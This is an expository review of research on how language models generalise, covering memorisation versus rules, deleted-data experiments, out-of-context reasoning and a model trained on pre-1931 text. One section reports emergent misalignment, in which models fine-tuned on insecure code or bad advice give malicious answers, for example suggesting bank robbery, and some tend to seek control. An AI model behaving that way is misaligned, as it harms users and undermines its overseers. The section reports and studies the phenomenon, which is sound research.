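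### What word frequency adds

Hofmann and colleagues also tested GPT-J on real words, using 48,995 adjectives from the Pile. In 89.5% of cases it preferred the noun that was more frequent in the Pile. For -ive adjectives the figure was 84.2%, even though the ending is a poor guide to the right noun. They argue that GPT-J must therefore have stored a good deal about individual words.

They then looked at adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occur over 100 times than about nouns that occur ten times or fewer. They argue that if it formed "selfishness" by a rule, it should be equally confident about rare and frequent nouns, because the rule ignores a word's frequency. The difference appeared for all ten adjective endings they tried, including those that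 almost always take -ness. It was larger for endings that are more evenly split between -ity and -ness, as one would expect if GPT-J relies more on its memory of a word when similar words take different endings.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule, which seems too strong. These nouns were all in the training text, so recall can explain why frequency matters. In linguistic theories that use rules, speakers don't store regular forms because they can always rebuild them, but a language model could store "selfishness" and also have a rule for new words in -ish. In their introduction, Hofmann and colleagues themselves list the possibility that a model memorises examples and generalises only by rule. To exclude it, they need the results on invented words, where the evidence is much weaker.

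Frequency also seems to separate GPT-J from people. When 22 native speakers chose nouns for the invented adjectives, the similarity learner matched the majority choice best when it counted each distinct word once, with 76% on -ive and 64% on -ous. GPT-J matched 63% and 50%, and GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, matched 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people generalise over distinct words, whereas language models generalise over every occurrence of a word. On this account, "manipulativeness" counts as one example of a noun in -ness for a person but as 1,544 examples for GPT-J.

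However, the speakers hardly agreed with each other on -ive and -ous. The 2024 preprint by Hofmann and colleagues reports agreement of 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous, compared with 0.899 for -ish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With eleven judgements per word, many of the majorities could easily have gone the other way, so I wouldn't put much weight on GPT-4 scoring below a coin toss. The preprint also reports that the learners fit GPT-4 better when they counted tokens rather than types, but the similarity learner beat the rule learner by only one word in 50 on -ive and two in 50 on -ous.

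A second comparison uses real words. People find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the rest, while GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities. Across all 19,320 words, frequency explained 37% of the variation in people's ratings and 75% in GPT-J's log probabilities. But models are trained to predict how often words occur, so their probabilities may be a poor proxy for a feeling of familiarity.

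### Deleting "a beautiful five days"

Researchers can make an existing item new to a model by deleting it from the training text, instead of inventing one. Counterfactual memorisation uses the same idea, but here researchers delete a whole category of sentences, which also removes near-copies of the item.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". Linguists call the pattern AANN, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. It is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "days" is plural. It is also rare, with 2,448 instances found in a training collection of 100 million tokens, about 0.02% of its utterances. They trained small models (97 million parameters) from scratch, some on the full collection and some on a version without these instances.

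The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text. Each came with four faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days" these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model got the item right only if it scored the good phrase above all four. The score for a phrase $C$ of $|C|$ tokens was

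$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \log \frac{P_{\text{model}}(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{P_{\text{frequency}}(C)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the phrase if each token appeared at its overall frequency, so a phrase doesn't score well just because its words are common.

Models trained on the full collection got about 70% right, and models trained without any detected instance still got 47%. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. That is too low, because the four comparisons all involve the same good phrase. If the five versions received random scores, the good one would come first 20% of the time. The 47% is still well above 20%, and simple models that use only runs of two or four words got 0%.

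The models could have learned from instances that the search missed, although it caught 17 of 18 in the last hand-checked sample. To test whether 300 leftover instances could teach a model a pattern, Misra and Mahowald replaced that many with a scrambled version, which made almost no difference. When they replaced all the instances with scrambled phrases of the form "five beautiful a days", the models scored 37% on the matching test. They did worse on the scrambled pattern after seeing thousands of examples than other models did on the real pattern after seeing none.

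Deleting the instances therefore rules out recall, except of any the search missed. It also rules out analogy to other AANN phrases, because a model can't get "a beautiful five days" from "a lovely six weeks" if both have been deleted. Something else in the training text must have supported the pattern.

### Deleting the relatives too

Misra and Mahowald had several guesses about what that was. They tested each by deleting the suspected evidence along with the AANN phrases and training again. They repeated other text to keep the amount of training equal.

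| Also deleted | Example | Instances | Effect on scores for AANN phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with other determiners | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" with plural nouns | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| The row above, plus amounts with singular verbs | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough adjectives after "a" or "an" to make numerals equally common there | "a beautiful" | 571,874 | Large drop |
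| Unrelated text, as a control | | As much text as in the row above | Smaller than the large drops |

Some measure phrases put "a" before a plural noun ("a few days"), and others treat a plural amount as a single thing ("6 months is a long time"). AANN phrases do both. Deleting the measure phrases lowered the scores much more than deleting unrelated text did. The four-word model showed no such drop, so short runs of words don't explain the effect.

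Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do in the original text, which is a more ordinary kind of evidence. This difference alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days", and the four-word model was highly sensitive to it. Part of the 47% could therefore come from knowing which kinds of words tend to appear next to each other. Misra and Mahowald report these effects as changes in average score, not accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the 47% would remain after each deletion.

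When the AANN phrases stayed in the text, deleting related phrases had much less effect. A model seems to use indirect evidence mainly when it lacks direct examples, at least for this pattern.

The experiment shows which sentences the models used but not how they used them. A model could have extended "a few days" to "a beautiful five days" because the phrases are similar, or it could have learned a rule that English may treat an amount as singular. Misra and Mahowald also split the AANN phrases into two halves, one with varied words in the pattern and one with much repetition. Models trained on the varied half generally gave new phrases higher scores. This result could support either explanation, because variety shows that the slots are open but also makes a new phrase more likely to resemble one in the training data.

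### Do later deletions agree?

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences were relevant. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead selected sentences using a statistical estimate of their influence. They studied 15 grammatical patterns, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pattern, they set aside the direct examples, deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of a Wikipedia collection) and retrained the model.

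Deleting the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency did, for all 15 patterns and all five starting models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The selected sentences tended to share structure with the pattern. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a harder pattern in which a relative clause separates "themselves" from the noun it refers to.

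Like Misra and Mahowald, Dai and colleagues found that related sentences matter. Their result goes further in one respect, because Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the training text. For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, deleting 60,000 of them did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence. But the largest losses generally came on patterns the models had barely learned, so some of the deleted sentences may have supported fragile habits rather than grammar.

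Deleting sentences from training text can also show that they had the opposite effect from the one expected. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) reports that removing sentences like "the clown made the child laugh" made the incorrect shorter form, "the clown laughed the child", less probable. One theory of how children learn English is that they keep hearing the longer form and infer that the shorter one isn't available. If language models learned this way, the deletion should have made the shorter form more probable. The longer sentences may instead have supported the shorter form by showing that the two structures are similar.

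Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Under the Influence*. They deleted four grammatical patterns from collections of up to 5.6 billion tokens, over fifty times as much text as Misra and Mahowald used. For models trained on the two largest collections, accuracy fell to about chance or below on three of the four patterns. One of these was the use of words like "any" and "anymore", which normally need a negation or something similar nearby. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on this pattern fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

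So models don't always recover a deleted pattern from related ones. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who added invented words to the training text and found that models learned from direct examples of their use but not from indirect ones. They suggest that earlier successes may be partly due to leftover word combinations that keep accuracy modestly above chance.

The choice of patterns probably explains part of the disagreement. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns likely to depend on specific examples, often tied to a few words such as "himself" or "any". Deleting those sentences removes much of what a model could learn about the words. By contrast, deleting "a beautiful five days" leaves thousands of other sentences with "beautiful", "five" and "days". The size of the effect is also uncertain, because each result comes from a single training run and performance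 on one of the three patterns was already below chance at 1.3 billion tokens before any deletion.

Sindlinger and colleagues tried the same method on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They took facts that a model trained on Wikipedia had learned, and deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and often sentences that mentioned only one. After retraining, accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but many individual answers changed. The original model had got about 660 of the facts right. The retrained model got 261 of those wrong, but it got roughly 160 others right that the original had got wrong. Some of these gains came from removing competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" largely gone from the text, the model could correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

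The model still got about 400 facts right after the deletion. It may have inferred some from related facts, or guessed them because the right answer was a common one. It may also have recalled some from sentences that the search missed, since a text can refer to a person or a country in many ways. Recall is harder to rule out for facts than for grammatical patterns because facts are harder to delete completely.

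## Identifying a hidden city from scattered distances

Researchers can add a fact instead of deleting one. They make up a name for something, train a model on documents that contain only indirect evidence about it, and then ask the model what the name stands for. No document states the answer, so the model can't recall it.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of test in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model now several generations old, on short documents about "City 50337". One put it 16,900 km from Sydney, another 11,800 km from Santiago. The city was Paris, but the documents never named it. They then asked the model which city City 50337 was, what country it was in and what people eat there, without giving any distances in the prompt. They call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. It is out-of-context because the evidence appears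 only in the training documents, and inductive because the model has to combine many of them.

Formally, there is a latent $z$, the hidden fact that generates the data (here, the city behind the code name). A training generator $\varphi_T$ produces the documents and a test generator $\varphi_E$ produces the questions:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

The documents and the questions both depend on $z$, but they have different forms. This matters because a model could learn to complete statements about distances without connecting them to anything else it knows. To choose boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington, it must have connected the code name with France.

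### Why no single document gives the city away

The distance from one known city only places the hidden city somewhere on a circle. These are approximate real distances for three candidates:

| | km from Santiago | km from Sydney | km from Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 11,650 | 16,950 | 6,500 |
| London | 11,650 | 17,000 | 6,800 |
| Mombasa | 11,600 | 11,700 | 450 |

Someone who knows only the distance from Santiago can't choose between Paris, London and Mombasa. Adding the distance from Sydney rules out Mombasa, but Paris and London still fit almost equally well. This is because Santiago, Paris and Sydney lie nearly on one line around the globe, so the circles of possible locations around Santiago and Sydney run almost side by side near Paris. With exact distances, the circles would cross at two points, Paris and a spot in the Atlantic west of Scotland, about 1,300 km away. Nairobi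 lies well off that line, and London is 300 km farther from it than Paris is, so the distance from Nairobi separates the two cities.

The training documents were less exact than this table. Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and then rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match the figures with exact distances memorised in pretraining. With errors this large, even three distances may not settle the matter, but many distances together can. If the errors are independent, an ideal reasoner would add up the evidence like this:

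$$\log P(z \mid d_1, \dots, d_n) = \log P(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i \mid z) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is how plausible the city was to begin with. Each document then makes the cities it fits more plausible relative to the others, usually only slightly.

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The documents compared each with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, since nearby cities would have made the task too easy. Each comparison came in five wordings. With a few comparisons between the hidden cities, this made 5,045 documents per city, or 25,225 in all.

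Two details made the task easier than the paper's abstract suggests. About half of the documents gave compass directions, such as City 50337 being north of Kinshasa, although the abstract describes them as containing only distances. The instructions at the top of every document also explained that a GPS company had given real cities ID numbers, so the model had to work out which city the ID stood for but was already told that it stood for a real one.

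### What the models answered

Treutlein and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning ten times with different code names, known cities and wordings. The models' predicted distances to new cities more than 2,000 km away were off by 283 km on average. The models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about food, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

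A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unnamed city simply because Paris is famous. To check for this, Treutlein and colleagues used a shuffled-name baseline on the open questions. They kept the target answer fixed, put different code names into the question, and measured how often the model still gave that answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 56% of the time for City 50337 and 50% of the time for the others. Then it has learned very little about City 50337 in particular. Averaged over the five cities, this baseline can't exceed 20%, because the probabilities of the five answers to any one question add up to at most 100%. The 56% is therefore far above what a habit of naming famous cities could produce. (For multiple-choice questions about the cities, they compared the models with GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning.)

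The city's fame did affect the models' answers, though. In a trial where the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 took it for Istanbul, even when the training documents included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. In the formula above, the first term seems to have outweighed the rest. Treutlein and colleagues chose five large, well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% is weak evidence of how often a model could identify an arbitrary town.

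The models also did worse on distances to cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one, probably because they had never trained on such short distances. Someone who had worked out that the city was Paris and used that knowledge would not have had this problem.

Because the code names are random, GPT-3.5 could not have recalled the answer, but it could still have used memorised distances. Its pretraining data may well have included the true distance between Paris and Sydney, which is close to the figure of 16,900 km. It could therefore have matched the figures to those it had stored for Paris, without using geometry. It would still have had to combine many documents, because a single rounded distance fits too many places.

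### Functions, coins and parities

Another task replaced the cities with 19 simple functions, such as $x + 14$ or $x/3$ rounded down, each named with six random letters. The training documents were snippets of Python that printed a function's output for one input between −99 and 98, without showing the function's source code. In one document the input was −75 and the output was −19. This fits dividing by four and rounding down, but also adding 56, so the model needs several documents to tell the two apart.

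After training the models on 96,000 documents, Treutlein and colleagues asked them to define each function in Python and ran the code to check it. The models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones like $3x + 2$. They could also invert functions. For a function that subtracts one, for example, they could give −75 as an input that produces −76. This is notable because the training documents always gave the input before the output, and earlier work had found that models trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple functions in pretraining.

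For eight of the functions, the training documents also included combinations, such as applying one function to the output of another. When asked to combine the other eleven, the models beat the baselines by only 6% for composition and 20% for addition and subtraction.

The models had about 13 examples for each pair of function and input, so they could have predicted outputs from a memorised table. Defining a function from such a table is harder, but $x + 14$ is common enough that pretraining may have helped. Treutlein and colleagues therefore repeated the task with larger constants and inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. Their sampling scheme gives roughly 2,400 direct examples per function for nearly 4,000 possible inputs, so a memorised table would have had large gaps. The models could still define functions such as $x + 883$.

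Accuracy varied widely even between similar functions. The models defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined $x + 5$ correctly, often answering $x + 1$, $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. They seem to have learned that the function added a small number without being able to state which one.

Another check casts doubt on how closely the definitions and calculations are connected. In the comments on an Alignment Forum post by Treutlein and colleagues, a member of the team compared each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with its accuracy in defining the same function, and found a correlation of only about 0.16. If a model used one internal rule for both, the correlation should be much higher, although arithmetic errors could hide some of the connection.

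The coin task shows most clearly that the models combined many documents. Each document reported one flip of a named coin, and the models had to say whether the coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Even an ideal reasoner needs at least 122 flips to get this right nine times in ten. All the models preferred the answer 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could tell from the strength of this preference which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. But the answers themselves were poor, and GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably tell a biased coin from a fair one.

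In the parity task, eight variables each stood for 0 or 1, and each document gave only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. The models then gave the correct value of a single variable an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some documents revealed the value of a single variable, because the sampling allowed repeats and a variable that appears twice has no effect on parity. If sums of four, five and six variables were equally common, this happened in about 6% of documents.

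All of these tasks give the model a name for the latent. To test whether models need one, Treutlein and colleagues also trained them on unlabelled input-output pairs from two functions, with one of the two chosen at random for each document. The models identified the two functions more often than chance but performed poorly overall.

### Learned in training or worked out at test time?

A model could in principle answer correctly without having identified Paris during training. It might store the individual distances, recall some of them when asked about City 50337, and only then work out the location. Treutlein and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because GPT-3.5 did badly even when the evidence was in the prompt and it didn't have to recall anything. They gave it 10, 100 or 200 training documents without any fine-tuning and asked the same questions, without letting it write out its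 reasoning. It beat the baselines on functions but not on cities, coins or parities.

This argument is reasonable but far from conclusive. The fine-tuned models trained on thousands of documents about each city, while the prompts contained 10 to 200, although results changed little across that range. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to suit fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts. More importantly, Chan and colleagues had found that models can generalise differently depending on whether information is stored in their weights or given in the prompt, so failure with a prompt is weak evidence about what a model can do with stored documents.

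Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer more direct evidence by looking at what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Each layer of a model updates the vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, by training a small add-on to one layer and leaving the original weights alone. In principle, the add-on could change the vectors differently for every text. In practice, it pushed them along almost the same line whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. Its effect was roughly

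$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is a strength. Researchers call $v$ a steering vector.

Wang, Engels and colleagues then skipped the add-on and trained a steering vector directly. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. It worked at least as well as the add-on. Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, for example, which it uses to answer questions about Japan and about food. Training finds a vector that makes the code name trigger that representation, and the rest of the model then works as usual.

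A commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' post had made a similar proposal a year earlier, arguing that GPT-4 could already discuss "$x - 176$", so fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to that idea. One reply pointed out that the models predicted training examples much more reliably than they defined functions, so a model can learn the training task without making that connection.

If the steering-vector account is right, training has reduced thousands of documents to one vector, and the model answers without recalling the distances in any particular document. That fits the definition of generalisation by rule better than that of analogy. But the inductive step is also smaller than it first appears, because the model only has to choose among ideas it already has. If famous cities have stronger representations, this would help to explain why the model mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

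The evidence for cities is thin. When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained add-ons to all layers, Gemma could hardly answer the test questions about cities or functions. When they trained an add-on to just one layer, it did well on functions but only moderately on Tokyo, the one city they show, and only for a few middle layers. The trained vectors also bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the vector for the real name minus the vector for the code name. Different training runs even produced different vectors for the same function. A single vector can be enough, but nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 identified Paris this way.

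In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a learned name can hold. They added new tokens to two open models with seven and eight billion parameters and trained only the vectors for those tokens. In one task, the models learned that each token was smaller than the next, then had to compare tokens further apart in the sequence. Across all the tasks, accuracy was an inconclusive 45% when training included only the minimum facts needed. With more varied examples, it rose to 65% for one model and 60% for the other.

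The models did better on tokens that were further apart in the order, even though comparing these would take a longer chain of logical steps. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the models had placed the tokens on a fuzzy scale, much as they represent numbers. However, the varied examples made some test questions easier, because a model that has learned that the fifth token is *not* smaller than the first needs only to reverse that fact to answer whether the first is smaller than the fifth.

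### From descriptions to examples, and back

In the city task, a model infers a fact from many examples. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed this order in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, training models on the facts before showing them examples. (Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation of what one observes.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, without any examples of the behaviour described. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put example answers in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

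GPT-4o was more likely to give its name as Pangolin after German answers. It mostly failed to identify itself as either of the other two chatbots, and answers full of words starting with vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The success with Pangolin doesn't require much reasoning, because an association between "German" and "Pangolin" would be enough. To recognise Albatross, the model also has to notice that the answers are wrong.

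In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on answers in which more and more words began with a vowel. A model that had already been trained on the descriptions adopted this pattern more strongly than one that hadn't. So the descriptions affected the model's behaviour somewhat, even though it rarely identified Axolotl from examples in the prompt.

Models can also describe habits they have picked up from examples. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and all its answers matched its training. A model trained to write insecure code described its code accurately 85% of the time. A model trained to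 get its partner in a game to say a secret word gave correct answers about the word 66% of the time for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

A steering vector could explain this apparent self-knowledge. A vector that pushes a model towards risk would make it choose the lottery and also answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, without any knowledge of its own behaviour. The results fit this explanation well. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector reproduced nearly the whole effect in each task. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and adding one vector when asking about the other behaviour produced accurate self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. One would expect more overlap if the models had learned a general way of inspecting themselves.

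### When narrow training has broad effects

Sometimes a model generalises much more broadly than its trainers intended. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and found that code wasn't essential. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Each set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

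This can be seen as another hidden-city problem, in which the hidden fact is the kind of character who would write the training answers. Bad advice about brakes probably comes from someone incompetent or malicious, and someone malicious would also give bad advice about money. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a direction in this activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Pushing the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned models the other way made them less so.

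Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's representation of the prompt was from the average representation of the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average correlation of −0.73). When they instead used a prompt to elicit an evil character, distance made no difference.

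If the models were using analogy, one would expect a steady decline with distance, whereas a rule such as "be malicious" should apply everywhere. But the measure uses the average of the training prompts, so it can't show that the models compared new prompts with particular stored ones. The correlation is also for the best-performing layer and appears to come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts single answers less well. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and such prompts give a model more room to be malicious. This was not a problem for insecure code, where the correlation was also strong.

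Li and colleagues also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for models trained on different kinds of advice, but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. This is strong evidence that no single direction causes all such cases in the open models they tested, though it doesn't rule out something more general in GPT-4o.

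*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad spread is still contested, and cites work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control, while those trained on wrong advice gave directly harmful recommendations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, that a general tendency to misbehave fits the narrow training data better and more stably than a tendency limited to one subject. If so, it should matter what else is in the training data.

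An experiment in *Activation Oracles* (2025) suggests that mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can limit broad misalignment. It used three kinds of bad advice that had caused broad misalignment in earlier work, but half of each training set was ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned on unrelated questions, at a rate of 18%. A general shift towards malice would have made the ordinary half of the training examples harder to predict.

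## Writing Python without having read any code

Researchers who delete sentences on a subject from modern training text can't be sure they found them all. A more drastic approach is to train a model only on text written before the subject existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, then tested the model on programming. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Python appeared in 1991, so if the cutoff holds, talkie can't recall any Python program from its training text.

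Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation. According to its model card, the twin was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. talkie did worse on factual knowledge, but roughly half of that gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930. Apart from its training data, then, talkie is a fairly ordinary model for its training budget.

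### A hundred attempts at each problem

The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest. A program then runs the function on test inputs and accepts it only if every output is correct.

Since talkie had never seen Python, Levine and colleagues put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt before each new problem. talkie therefore had to learn the language in context, from a handful of examples. They scored the models by pass@100, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of solving it is

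$$1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

This is about 63% for $p = 0.01$ and nearly 10% for $p = 0.001$. Pass@100 can therefore detect an ability that is much too weak to show up in single attempts. But it also counts lucky guesses, because the model doesn't have to identify which of its 100 attempts is correct.

Levine and colleagues tested a series of such pairs, with training computation varying about a thousandfold. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. The axis on the results chart ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models presumably solved no more than about a quarter of the problems. All the correct answers from the models trained on old text were either simple one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

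The gap between the twins doesn't directly measure how much reading code helps. The web-trained twin may have read solutions to HumanEval problems, which had been online for years, so part of its score could be recall. talkie also had to learn from badly scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Poor scans may be especially harmful for programming, since they are full of stray punctuation, and a Python program with one stray bracket won't run.

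Because its training text is old, talkie could not have recalled a stored program, but it could have copied from the prompt. Making a small change to an example is close to generalisation by analogy, except that the example is in the prompt and not in the weights. Even the one-line programs may have needed little more than such a change. To add two inputs, talkie could take "return" from the examples and "x + y" from an old algebra book.

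A simple baseline would help here, as it did with the invented adjectives. A program could make 100 attempts at each problem, each time copying the most similar function in the prompt and changing one symbol at random. If it solved nearly as many problems as talkie, we could infer very little from the scores about what talkie had learned.

### One character in a cipher

Levine and colleagues give one successful answer in full. The problem concerns a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet and wraps round at the end. If the letters are numbered from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", encoding and decoding are

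$$y = (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad x = (y - 5) \bmod 26$$

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter "x" has number 23, so encoding gives 28, which wraps round to 2, the letter "c". Decoding "c" gives −3, which wraps round to 23, the letter "x" again.

The prompt contained the complete encoding function, followed by the first line of a decoding function and a description of its job. talkie copied the encoder and changed one character:

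```
encoder:  chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
decoder:  chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

Here `ord` turns a character into a number, `chr` turns a number back into a character, and `%` gives the remainder. Levine and colleagues write that this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions", meaning functions that undo one another.

This reading has some support. The line contains three plus or minus signs, and talkie changed the only one that would work. Changing the minus to a plus gives a function that moves letters 17 places forward, and changing the last plus to a minus makes the program crash.

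But talkie had 100 attempts. A model that usually copied the encoder unchanged, but flipped one of the three signs at random in 3% of its attempts, would be correct once in 100 attempts on average. It would have a 63% chance of solving the problem by luck. Levine and colleagues don't report how many of talkie's attempts were correct, or what the wrong ones looked like. They also picked this answer as an illustration, so it is probably among the more impressive ones.

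The answer was also lucky because of how Python handles negative numbers. In Python, the remainder of −3 after division by 26 is 23, which the decoder needs. In some other languages, including C, it is −3, and the same edit would produce the wrong character for every encoded letter from "a" to "e". talkie had little chance to learn which convention Python follows. It could still have understood inverse functions, since a person who understood them but didn't know Python might well have written the same line.

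A third possibility, between luck and understanding, is that talkie learned from the many examples of arithmetic and opposites in old books that opposite words tend to go with opposite signs. If so, the request to decode would make a minus sign more likely in the copied line, even if the model had no representation of one function undoing another. That would be a real generalisation from text about other things, but a much shallower one than Levine and colleagues suggest.

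Fairly cheap experiments could tell these apart:

- Count the edits across all the attempts. If talkie flipped the right sign far more often than the other two, it wasn't editing at random.
- Keep the encoder in the prompt, but ask for a function that shifts the letters five places *further*. If the minus sign appears just as often, the request to decode had nothing to do with it.
- Use an encoder with two steps, such as doubling a number and adding 3. To undo $y = 2x + 3$, a function has to subtract 3 first and then halve the result. Changing the sign gives $2y - 3$, which is wrong, so a habit of swapping signs would fail where a grasp of inverse functions should succeed.

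The last experiment seems the most interesting. The GPT-3.5 models in Treutlein and colleagues' function task could also invert functions, but they were pretrained on a lot of code. talkie's ability would have had to come from mathematics books or from the few examples in its prompt.

### How clean is text from before 1931?

Models trained on historical text can still pick up later information, although Levine and colleagues call them "contamination-free by construction". In their own report, talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

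Levine and colleagues report that later facts can get into the training data through modern documents with the wrong date and old documents with introductions or footnotes added later. To filter out such documents, they built a classifier that looks for anachronistic runs of words, but it missed some.

Most later text seems to be absent. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured the probability it assigned to them. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary modern model, changed comparatively little. These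 averages could easily hide a few leaked documents, though.

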